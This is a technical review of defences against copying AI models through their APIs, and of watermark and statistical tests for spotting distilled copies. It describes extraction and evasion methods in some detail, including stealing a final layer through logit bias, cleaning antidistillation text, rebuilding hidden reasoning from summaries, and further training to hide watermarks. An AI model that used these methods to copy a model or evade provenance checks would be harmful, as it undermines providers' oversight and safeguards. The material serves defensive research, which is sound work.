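# Defending AI models against distillation and detecting distilled copies

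## How a model is copied through its API, and what withholding probabilities prevents

In distillation, a developer trains one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). AI companies routinely distil their own models because a small student costs far less to run than its teacher. Distillation also works on another company's model. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, on their own servers. They sell access through an API, an interface that takes a customer's request and returns the model's answer. A customer who saves enough answers can train a student on them. If the provider's terms forbid this, it is unauthorised distillation, which providers call a distillation attack.

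Copying matters for safety as well as revenue. A provider that keeps the weights private can refuse dangerous requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. This safety argument for keeping them private is weaker if customers can rebuild much of the model from its answers. Providers and researchers have responded with defences that withhold part of the output, alter the text to make it less useful for training, or add a watermark that might later reveal a copy. The question is whether these defences make API access meaningfully safer than publishing the weights.

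### Soft targets and sampled text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the system draws the next token from them. Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Providers often hide the trace or show a summary.

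A student model can train on the teacher's probabilities or on its text. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used the probabilities, which they called soft targets. They argued that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers are informative. For example, an image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a small one made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. They then removed every 3 from a student's training data. After they corrected one number in the student, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, even though it had never seen a 3 in training.

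For language models, the two kinds of training minimize these loss functions. Let p be the teacher's probabilities, q the student's, cₜ the prompt plus everything written before position t, and yₜ the token the teacher wrote at position t.

Soft targets: L = − Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) · log q(v | cₜ)

Sampled text: L = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

The inner sum in the soft-target loss runs over every token v in the vocabulary, so the student learns the probability the teacher assigned to each one. When the student is trained on sampled text, it learns only which tokens the teacher sampled. Kim and Rush introduced training on whole sentences generated by the teacher for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), and this remains the standard way to copy a model that returns only text.

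If the API samples each token yₜ from the teacher's unaltered probabilities p, the sampled-text loss equals the soft-target loss on average. Sampled text therefore gives the copier the same training signal with more noise, which is why withholding the probabilities can slow copying without preventing it.

### What publishing the weights gives away

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep them permanently and run the model where the developer cannot see. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a host can monitor use, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards, and discontinue the model, but loses all these controls over a downloaded copy. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), enough fine-tuning can also undo the safeguards of any model, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open models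 for that purpose. There are methods for making open models resist such tampering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that reversed them with fewer than 100 training examples.

A successful copier ends up in much the same position as someone who has downloaded the teacher's published weights, but with a weaker model. Whoever trained the student has its weights, and the teacher's provider cannot turn it off. It therefore seems right to judge a defence by how much of the teacher's ability the copier obtains, how much the copier must spend to obtain it, and whether the provider can still notice and intervene. Publishing the weights is the worst case on all three measures, because it gives away all the teacher's ability for the cost of a download and nobody can intervene afterwards.

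### What the probabilities reveal about the weights

The oldest defence is to stop returning logits and log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities). One reason to do this concerns the model's weights, and explaining it takes only a little linear algebra.

A model computes its logits in one last linear step. It condenses what it has read into a hidden vector h of d numbers, where d is the model's width, and multiplies that by an output matrix W with one row for each token:

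z = W h

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the width is 1,000. Each logit vector z then has 50,000 entries, but it is a weighted sum of the same 1,000 columns of the final layer's matrix W, so the vectors span at most 1,000 dimensions no matter how many prompts a customer sends. A customer can find the width by collecting 1,200 vectors and counting the independent directions. (Log-probabilities are the logits minus one constant per prompt, which adds at most one dimension.) The same calculation yields W multiplied by an unknown 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, so the customer recovers the final layer's 50 million weights up to an unknown linear mixing of the columns.

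Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to commercial models, with OpenAI's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). No API returned full logit vectors, but OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a "logit bias" to the scores of chosen tokens. The team used this bias to push four unlikely tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a fixed reference token, and subtracted the bias they had added. In the example above, one full vector would take 12,500 such requests and a thousand vectors would take 12.5 million, but requests to small models were very cheap.

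| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the team not to publish the last two. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness. They spent under $1,000 to estimate gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096.

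The attack reached only the final layer. The earlier layers involve non-linear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method past even one such step. By the first measure, almost nothing leaked, because the final layer cannot produce answers without the layers that feed it. The finding still mattered because nobody had previously extracted exact parameters from a deployed language model.

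According to the blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which shares its title with the paper, Google changed its API after the 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. These limits make the attack harder but still possible. The most precise version that works without log-probabilities takes 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 for the original. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

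Access to log-probabilities has since narrowed further. Users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, report that none of the company's reasoning models since o1-preview has returned them. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) write in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that few deployed models now expose them. Where log-probabilities are still available, they leak small details about the model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used one API call to identify the number format a model computes in.

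In theory, unrestricted logits could reveal much more than one layer. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, consider the table of a model's logits across many prompts and many continuations. In real models, a much simpler table, of low rank, approximates it fairly well. They prove that if the approximation is good enough, a customer who can request logits for any text can learn a close imitation of the whole model in polynomial time. With only random samples, the same task is widely believed to be intractable in the worst case. This is the best argument for withholding logits, but it has two gaps. The proof holds only if the approximation error shrinks much faster with rank than it did in the model they measured. And even without logits, an API customer has an advantage over someone given random samples, because the customer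 can choose prompts and repeat them.

### Returning altered probabilities

Some providers may still want to return logits, since customers use them to judge how confident a model is. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, propose to alter them first. They start from conditional mutual information:

I(X; Z | Y) = H(X | Y) − H(X | Z, Y)

Here X is the input, Z the logits, Y the correct next token, and H measures uncertainty. The quantity measures how much the logits reveal about the input to someone who already knows the correct token. Many prompts lead to the same next token, but the logits differ with the context, and soft targets give the student this extra information. If the provider returned only the correct token, the quantity would be zero.

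The defence multiplies every logit vector by a learned matrix, the identity plus a low-rank correction. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and the team's chosen rank of 32, the correction has 3.2 million entries, compared with 2.5 billion for a full matrix. The team trains the matrix to keep the correct token's score high, so that the teacher stays accurate, and to make the altered logits push a student's weights in a different direction from the original logits. Because the copier's model is unknown, the team computes both directions on a proxy student and penalises agreement between them. By the end of training, the two directions were slightly more than 90 degrees apart.

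The supporting theorem shows only that the altered logits carry no more information about the input than the originals, which is true of any function of the originals. If the matrix is invertible, as the identity plus a low-rank term nearly always is, the altered logits carry exactly as much information, and anyone who learned the matrix could undo the change. They also still span d dimensions, so they reveal the model's width. Any protection comes from misleading the student's training, which has to be demonstrated in experiments.

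The defence works, but unevenly. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it lowered the teacher's score by 3.4 points, from 53.8% to 50.4%. A 3-billion-parameter student fell from 50.8% to 44.0%, below the 49.4% it reached when trained on the dataset's own worked solutions without a teacher. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the same student fell only from 73.1% to 71.7%. It scored 68.4% without a teacher, so copying the defended teacher still helped. The average loss on GSM8K was 4.5 points for students that were not used to train the matrix and 8.8 points for the proxy students that were.

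Fang and colleagues tested only copiers who train on logits. A copier who finds the logits harmful can discard them and train on the text alone, and the team's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, suggest that this copier might lose little accuracy. MMLU comes without written explanations, so the team had models write them, using the teacher itself for the Qwen models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student reached 59.9% from this text alone and 60.5% when standard distillation added the unaltered logits.

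### Copying without probabilities

A customer can estimate a hidden probability by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting how often a token appears. If the token's true probability is 0.3, the standard error after 100 samples is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 0.046, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.25 and 0.35. Making it ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many samples. A token with a probability of one in 10,000 appears only about once in 10,000 requests, and the customer has to repeat the sampling for every position in every text. Withholding probabilities therefore works well at preventing the precise measurements that Carlini and colleagues needed.

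A student can be trained without the teacher's exact probabilities. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter student on random draws from its teacher, with about 12 distinct tokens at each position. It matched a student that saw the full probabilities, with a loss of 2.75 for both, against 2.81 with no teacher. Naively using the exact probabilities of the top 12 tokens gave 2.87, worse than having no teacher, because it trains the student to give every other token zero probability. The random draws don't introduce this bias. In this version of the method, the student's targets are the frequencies of the drawn tokens, which a customer could collect from text. To do so, the customer must be able to fix the beginning of the answer and sample what comes next, which some APIs no longer allow.

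Most copiers would not bother with probabilities, because training on ordinary text already works. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) collected 200,000 responses from GPT-5-Chat. They used these to train an open 14-billion-parameter student model against a second network, which learned to distinguish the student's answers from GPT-5-Chat's. On a chat evaluation judged by GPT-4o, the student scored 52.1 and GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. But the student had scored 50.0 before distillation, so the evaluation barely separated it from GPT-5-Chat to begin with. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the student would do on harder work.

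The methods differ more on competition mathematics. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them using the same student, teacher and problems. Across four contests, the student averaged 15.6% before training and the teacher 56.5%. Training on stored teacher answers raised the student's score only to 17.3%. Standard distillation from logits, applied to the student's own attempts, raised it to 32.8%, closing 42% of the gap with the teacher. The paper's text-only method reached 45.9%, closing 74% of the gap. In that method, the teacher compares its own solutions with the student's attempts, writes a list of criteria, and marks each attempt against them. The student then learns from the marks by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training rewards the good ones. Some of the gain may come from the reinforcement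 learning itself, since the main comparison has no student that received it without a teacher. Even so, on this test a copier without the logits did better than one that used them in standard distillation.

This method gives the provider a chance to interrupt the copying, because Hong and colleagues' student needed its teacher throughout training. For every problem, the teacher had to supply four reference solutions, a new list of criteria and marks on eight attempts. A copier who trains on stored answers can collect them all and then stop using the API. Hong and colleagues' method produces a longer and more unusual series of requests, which the provider can cut off partway. Those requests are still hard to detect. Jiang (2026) observes in *DistillGuard* that a single distillation request looks no different from a legitimate one, so a provider has to find the pattern across many requests.

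## Controlled experiments on making a model's text harder to learn from

Copiers can work from text alone, so a provider that wants to stop them has to change the text. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed the method that later researchers have tested most closely. A language model often has several acceptable next tokens, and antidistillation sampling shifts the choice towards those that would make a student model worse if it were trained on them.

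### How antidistillation sampling chooses tokens

Like Fang and colleagues' defence, the method uses a proxy student in place of the copier's unknown model. The proxy has weights θ and token probabilities q. The provider picks a task to protect, such as school mathematics, and measures the proxy's loss ℓ(θ) on that task. A higher loss means worse performance.

Suppose the proxy took one small training step on a token v that follows the text c. Training makes v more likely, so the weights would move to

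θ′ = θ + η ∇ log q(v | c; θ)

Here η is the size of the step and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The harm of v is the change in the task loss, divided by the step size. For a small step it is approximately a dot product of two gradients:

harm(v) = [ℓ(θ′) − ℓ(θ)] / η ≈ ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇ log q(v | c; θ)

If the harm is positive, training on v would make the proxy worse at the task.

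Calculating this directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the answer. Savani and colleagues avoid this because the same dot product has a second meaning. It is also the rate at which log q(v) changes when the weights move in the direction g = ∇ℓ(θ), which is the direction that raises the task loss fastest. The provider can therefore make a copy of the proxy, nudge its weights a small distance ε along g, and compare the two versions:

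harm(v) ≈ [log q(v | c; θ + εg) − log q(v | c; θ)] / ε

The provider computes g once, in advance. Running each version of the proxy once per position then gives the harm of every token in the vocabulary. The harmful tokens are those that a slightly worse proxy would be more likely to write.

The teacher then samples from adjusted probabilities. At the standard temperature, these are

p′(v) ∝ p(v | c) · exp(λ · harm(v))

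The number λ sets the strength of the defence, and λ = 0 leaves the teacher unchanged. Here is a made-up case with three possible tokens and λ = 0.5:

| Token | Teacher's probability | Harm | Probability × exp(0.5 × harm) | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 | 0.303 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.544 | 0.47 |

The average harm to a student rises from −0.1 to about 0.68 because the teacher now writes its preferred token 26% of the time instead of 50%, and its least preferred token 47% of the time instead of 20%. The same shift that protects the teacher also lowers the quality of its text. If C begins a mistaken step, paying customers receive the mistake too. The method is only worthwhile if enough tokens harm a student without spoiling the answer.

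### The original result and a stronger copier

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The proxy and student come from different developers, but harm measured on the proxy still carried over to the student. The team compared the method with raising the temperature, which flattens the teacher's probabilities and makes unlikely tokens more common. Both methods could spoil the text so badly that training on it made the student worse. Raising the temperature did this only once the teacher's own accuracy had fallen to 20%, whereas the teacher still scored 70% with antidistillation sampling.

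Libon and colleagues summarise the trade-off on GSM8K as about 40% lower student accuracy for a 20-point drop in the teacher's. The ratio is favourable, but the teacher's loss is large, since it goes from getting about one problem in ten wrong to about three in ten. Accuracy also understates the damage to the text. Savani and colleagues print a sample from a teacher at 71% accuracy in which the reasoning begins by repeating the word "fiber" and declining to help with sales calculations, then solves the problem correctly.

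Libon and colleagues argue that such results mean little until a defender specifies what the copier can do. Their threat model defines a query budget (how many requests the copier can send), a data budget (how many different prompts the copier has) and an interface (what the API accepts and returns). They set no limit on the copier's computing, because the provider can't control it. The original test assumed a copier who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever the model returns.

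The retest used the same three models and 5,231 GSM8K prompts, and focused on five settings of λ at which the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy.

| What the copier was allowed | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| One query per prompt, no cleaning | Worse than no distillation at the stronger settings |
| One query per prompt, cleaned text | Better than no distillation at all five settings |
| Twice as many queries, cleaned text | Almost full recovery at the three mildest settings |
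| Up to four times as many queries, cleaned text, control over how the answer begins | Almost full recovery at all five settings |

Cleaning helps the copier because the altered text often contains long runs of repeated nonsense, which are easy to find and delete. After more thorough cleaning, the student lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher, so the defence no longer hurt the copier more than the provider. Extra queries help because the copier can ask again after a wrong answer. Controlling the opening of the answer helps because it makes the rest of the answer more certain, and the defence changes the teacher's choices most easily where the teacher is uncertain. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic removed the option to control the opening.

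A provider could try to limit repeat queries, but honest customers need them too, because the defence gives them more wrong answers. Libon and colleagues estimated how many attempts an honest customer would need at each setting and gave the copier the same number. At the stronger settings, this was enough for almost complete recovery.

The copier in these tests could tell which responses to request again because GSM8K comes with correct answers. Most essays and research questions have no answer key, so a copier would often lack this advantage. Doubling the queries to overcome the defence also roughly doubles the copier's API bill and gives the provider more activity to notice. Very strong settings did resist the extra queries, but they weakened the teacher so much that it was hardly worth copying. At one of these settings, it solved only 67% of GSM8K's simple problems within 16 attempts.

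Other teams alter the text differently. Ma and colleagues rewrite the reasoning trace after the teacher has finished it, and Li and colleagues fine-tune the teacher itself. Hartman and colleagues study whether a copier could recognise that a defence is in use, since a copier has to spot the altered passages to clean them. Jiang's *DistillGuard* compares nine defence configurations. According to Libon and colleagues, all these evaluations assumed a copier who sends each prompt once and does not clean the text, so the protection they measured is probably close to the most a provider could expect. Allouah and colleagues, however, considered a copier who adapts by giving more weight to the traces that seem likely to teach the student most. Antidistillation defences were significantly less effective against this student.

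### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Developers of reasoning models often follow distillation with reinforcement learning, and a copier with enough computing power has little reason to stop after training on the teacher's text. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should judge a defence only after both stages.

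They first showed why a copier would want to use both distillation and reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on maths problems, using traces from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for distillation, and averaged its accuracy over GSM8K and two harder tests, Minerva Math and MATH-500. The student scored 19.8% after distillation alone, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone and 30.5% after distillation then reinforcement learning. Distillation increased the range of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning can then make those occasional successes reliable. Altered text may therefore still be useful to a copier even if a student trained on it makes many mistakes, provided that the student sometimes finds the right approach.

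The team then tested antidistillation sampling on two students. At the low, mild and high settings, the defence cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The team did not test the high setting on the larger student. The scores are again averages over the three tests. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

| Text used for distillation | Qwen2.5-0.5B before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B after RL | Llama-3.2-3B before RL | Llama-3.2-3B after RL |
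|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low setting | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild setting | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High setting | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

The mild setting lowered the Qwen student's score by 7.3 points before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. Javaheri and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence breaks, but even unaltered text added only 0.3 points to what this student achieved through reinforcement learning alone. Since copying gave almost no benefit for the defence to remove, the closing of the gap is weak evidence about whether the student still learned anything from the altered text.

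The Llama student is a better test, because training on unaltered text raised its final score by 3.6 points. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on altered text still finished 5.6 and 6.5 points behind the one trained on unaltered text, and also behind the one with no teacher. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the defence may simply have produced a worse teacher. They may be right, but the copier still gained nothing. The stronger objection to antidistillation sampling is therefore the teacher's loss of accuracy, rather than the student's ability to recover through reinforcement learning. On this student, the defence had no noticeable effect until the teacher had lost 10% of its accuracy, which is probably more than a commercial provider would accept.

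### What a reasoning summary gives away

Javaheri and colleagues also tested the simpler defence of showing a summary instead of the reasoning trace. They asked whether a copier could rebuild useful training material from the summary and the final answer. They began with an open teacher, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so they could compare the rebuilt material with the real traces. A second model summarised the traces, and a weak 3-billion-parameter model expanded the summaries into full solutions. The student was again Llama-3.2-3B.

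| Training of the student | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces, then RL | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Rebuilt traces, then RL | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces, after a second round of both stages | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
| Rebuilt traces, after a second round of both stages | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on rebuilt traces was behind the one trained on full traces on all three tests. After the first round, it had caught up on the two harder tests, where both students clearly beat reinforcement learning alone, but it was still 12 points behind on GSM8K. The second round closed that gap but left it about two points behind on the harder tests. So the summaries kept most of what was useful in the traces, though perhaps not all of it.

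Solutions that the weak model wrote without seeing any summaries gave the student no lasting benefit on the harder problems, so the useful information came from the summaries. But students trained directly on the summaries also gained nothing after reinforcement learning. The summaries seem to contain the important steps in a form too compressed for a small student to learn from.

The team repeated the test with the commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They obtained the full hidden traces for Claude and GPT-5 mini, but not for Gemini, through a weakness that they reported to the providers. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, students trained on rebuilt traces again performed about as well after reinforcement learning as students trained on the full ones.

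These experiments were small in ways that favour the copier. No student that went through both stages had more than 3 billion parameters, and every test was in mathematics. The problems were also easy for the commercial teachers. The median hidden trace from Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 175 tokens long, so a summary had little to leave out. The small student may also have been unable to learn more from a stronger teacher. It averaged 29.1% over the three tests with full traces from Claude and 30.5% with traces from the open Qwen model. Because Claude was no better a teacher than Qwen here, the experiment cannot show how much of Claude's ability its summaries pass on to a student.

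### Beyond short maths problems

Figures attributed to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggest that summaries offer more protection on harder tasks. In an internal experiment, it was reported that a student trained on full reasoning solved 80.4% of the software-engineering tasks in SWE-bench Verified and a student trained on summaries solved 71.8%. On those figures, the student trained on summaries failed 44% more tasks.

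Results also depend on when researchers test the student. According to Javaheri and colleagues, an evaluation in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report measured performance immediately after distillation. In the maths experiments, rebuilt traces also looked clearly worse than full ones at that stage, but much of the difference disappeared later.

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any general defence applied to one response at a time can solve the problem. A mathematician who wants to check a proof and a copier who wants to train on it may both ask for every step. Removing steps hurts both, and customers can move to a competitor whose model still shows the steps. A provider can justify refusing all requests on some dangerous subjects, but not on mathematics or programming. Like Jiang, the team therefore recommends looking for patterns across many requests, which is difficult because copiers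 can spread their requests over many accounts.

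## Statistical tests for whether a model is a distilled copy

If a copier gets past these defences, the provider can still try to prove that a suspect model was trained on the provider's outputs. Most tests look for a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that someone with a secret key can detect. The provider adds the watermark to its model's text, and a student model trained on enough of that text may begin to reproduce the pattern.

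### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced one of the simplest watermarks in 2023. Before the model writes each token, a hash function (a fixed scrambling rule) combines the secret key with the last few tokens to select a fraction γ of the vocabulary, called the green list. The system adds a constant to the logit of every green token, so the model chooses green tokens more often. The list changes with the context, so readers see no steady preference for particular words.

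To test a text of T tokens, someone with the key rebuilds the green lists and counts the green tokens, g. Text written without the key should contain about γT of them. The test measures the excess in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

A student usually picks up only a weaker form of its teacher's watermark. Suppose γ, the expected share of green tokens in unwatermarked text, is 0.25, and 26.5% of the student's tokens are green. A sample of 10,000 tokens would then contain 2,650 green tokens instead of the expected 2,500. The standard deviation is 43, so z is about 3.5, which a model not trained on the teacher's output would reach less than once in 3,000 tests. In 1,000 tokens, the same share gives a z of only 1.1, which such a model would reach about one time in seven. A watermark one-third as strong needs nine times as much text for the same z. The formula also treats the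 tokens as independent. A model that repeats a phrase repeats its green tokens too, so the tester should count each combination of context and token only once.

In 2024, a team led by Tom Sander showed that language models trained on watermarked text pick up a detectable trace of the watermark. The team called this property radioactivity.

### Choosing tokens that a student will learn

The plain green-list method raises every green token's logit equally, including tokens that almost never fit the context. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) concentrate the mark where a student is likely to learn it. They adapt antidistillation sampling, using the proxy student to help find tokens that would make a student write more green tokens after training.

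Let q(v) be the proxy's probability for token v, and let L be the total probability it gives to green tokens. The teacher's logit for v then changes by λ, the strength of the mark, multiplied by

q(v) · (1 − L) if v is green, or −q(v) · L if it is not.

If L is 0.6, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets 0.16, and a green token with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.0004. A token outside the list with a probability of 0.3 gets −0.18. The mark therefore mostly affects choices between plausible tokens.

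Xu and colleagues also use a more cautious test than z. They calculate the p-value as exp(−2T(g/T − γ)²), which is an upper limit on the probability of seeing such an excess by chance. For the 10,000-token example above, this gives 0.011, compared with about 0.0003 from z.

In their most realistic test, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, the students were Llama-3.2-3B, and the tester could only sample tokens from the students. The team trained 100 students on marked answers to GSM8K problems and 100 on unmarked answers. At a threshold that flagged none of the unmarked students, the new method detected 55% of the marked ones and the plain green list detected 24%. With no false alarms in 100 students, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The mark also reduced the share of problems the teacher solved from about 90% to 67%. The tester used text from the same problems the students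 had trained on, and a provider would have to find those problems in its logs or guess them.

### Watermarks that preserve the teacher's quality

Some newer watermarks avoid this cost by changing only the source of randomness. In the Gumbel-max method, the key and the preceding tokens give every candidate token v a random-looking number R(v) between 0 and 1. The system writes the token with the largest value of

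R(v)^(1/p(v))

where p(v) is the model's probability for v. If two words are equally likely, the one with the larger R wins. Averaged over all possible keys, this picks each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would. With any one key, however, the same context keeps favouring the same tokens, and a student can learn these preferences.

The watermark in *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between two keys so that a repeated prompt can produce different answers. The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher answer 5,000 maths problems with TextSeal, with plain Gumbel-max, with Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text watermark, and with no watermark. They kept between 1,991 and 2,408 good traces from each set and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student on them.

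All three watermarks carried over to the student models, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁹ for TextSeal. However, the watermarks did not discourage copying, since the watermarked students still scored between 75.2% and 79.9% on GSM8K, compared with 75.5% for the unmarked control and 64.5% before distillation.

The test conditions were ideal for the provider. Sander and colleagues fed each student the traces it had trained on, recorded its most likely next token at every position, and scored more than a million predictions. A provider would need the suspect model's weights and a copy of its training text to run the same test.

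### Detecting a watermark from answers alone

If the suspect is available only through an API, the tester can sample its answers and count the tokens that the watermark favours. This works poorly because the student has to reproduce the same short contexts in which it saw the mark. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) instead takes a small clean model, called a probe, and calculates the direction in which training on the suspect's answers would move the probe's weights. It does the same for teacher text marked with the real key and for text marked with 999 decoy keys that the provider never used.

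Most of each direction reflects the subject and format of the text, so the team removes the components that also vary among clean models. If the suspect trained on the teacher's marked text, the rest of its direction should align more closely with the real key's direction than with those of the decoys. If the real key ranks first among 1,000 keys, the p-value is 0.001.

The team trained 1,200 student models from 24 base models for each version of the watermark. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. Counting tokens detected 29% and 1%, respectively. Preparing the comparison took about 450 GPU-hours, but testing each suspect took about 1.6 GPU-hours and 1,900 answers.

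The test depends heavily on how the copier trained the student and what the tester asks. These results are for students based on Qwen2.5-3B, with the three-token watermark and a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Condition | Copies detected |
|---|---|
| Standard test | 99% |
| Similar maths questions, different system prompt | 83% |
| Questions from MATH, another maths dataset | 38% |
| Questions from GSM8K | 10% |
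| Programming questions | 4% |
| At most 10% of training traces marked | About 1%, the same as chance |
| Further reinforcement learning | 93–100% |
| Further training on multilingual maths text | 4% |
| Further training on programming and science text | 1% |

Further training can hide a distilled model's mark from a test that sees only the model's answers. When Chang and colleagues trained their students further on just 1,900 unmarked programming and science traces, detection by this test fell to chance, while the students' GSM8K accuracy rose by 2.4 points. This is evidence against their argument that a copier can escape detection only by giving up the ability it wanted to copy. A test with access to the weights and the original training traces still detected 95% of these students, so the mark had survived. Paraphrasing the teacher's traces before distillation also hid the mark from the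 answer-only test. Developers routinely train a model further after distillation, so a copier could defeat the answer-only test unintentionally.

### Planting a phrase in the traces

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, plant specific content rather than a pattern in word choice. A second model inserts a secret pairing, of the form "trigger = target", into 10% of the teacher's reasoning traces. To test a suspect model later, the provider prompts it with the trigger and checks whether it produces the target.

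With 20 prompts, this method detected copies in 99–100% of trials for all three student models, with false alarms in at most 2%. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.0% because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. The mark also survived paraphrasing and a filter that deleted the three tokens on each side of every equals sign.

This is the best detection result from a method that needs only the suspect model's answers, but the copiers in the experiment did not know which phrase to look for. A copier who searched the traces for recurring odd phrases might find the pairing and delete it. Ma and colleagues measured the low false-alarm rate on undistilled models, so it may not apply to models trained on other teachers' outputs.

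### Tests that need no planted mark

A watermark can't reveal a copy if the copier collected the text before the provider began watermarking. In October 2026, Chen and Du's short conference paper *Poster* proposed a test that works on unmarked text. It compares the suspected copy with shadow models, which the tester trains to learn how copies and models that aren't copies behave.

Chen and Du trained 50 distilled shadow models on reasoning from the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 50 independent shadows on reference answers to the same questions. The shadows and the suspects all started from Llama-3.2-3B. Chen and Du then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions. For each question, they divided the likelihood of the suspect's score for a distilled model by its likelihood for an independent one, then added up the logarithms of these ratios. Single questions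 separated distilled models from independent ones poorly, but the totals separated them completely.

With M independent shadows, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of independent shadows scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (M + 1)

With 50 independent shadows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. At that significance level, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent ones. A p-value of 0.001 would require at least 999 independent shadows, which would be very expensive for a large model. When suspects were trained on paraphrased reasoning instead, the test still flagged them at the 5% level, but their scores fell between those of the other distilled suspects and the independent ones.

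Chen and Du acknowledge that the test assumes the provider knows some of the suspect model's training questions and can imitate its training procedure. The experiment also included no independent shadow models trained on another model's reasoning. If an innocent developer distilled its own larger model, the resulting model might also predict the reasoning of the provider's model unusually well. The experiment therefore can't show whether the test detects distillation from the provider's model specifically or distillation in general.

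The tests also require different kinds of access to the suspect:

| Test | Planted mark | What the tester needs from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| TextSeal | Yes | Its weights and training text |
| Antidistillation Fingerprinting | Yes | Its weights, or sampled next tokens after text the tester supplies |
| Watermark Basins | Yes | About 1,900 ordinary answers |
| Trace rewriting | Yes | Up to 20 ordinary answers |
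| Distillation inference (Chen and Du) | No | Token probabilities, or its top next token throughout the teacher's text |

The top-token version of Chen and Du's test requires the tester to start the suspect model's answer with the teacher's words, which some APIs no longer allow, although Chen and Du describe this version as needing only generated text.

### What a positive result proves

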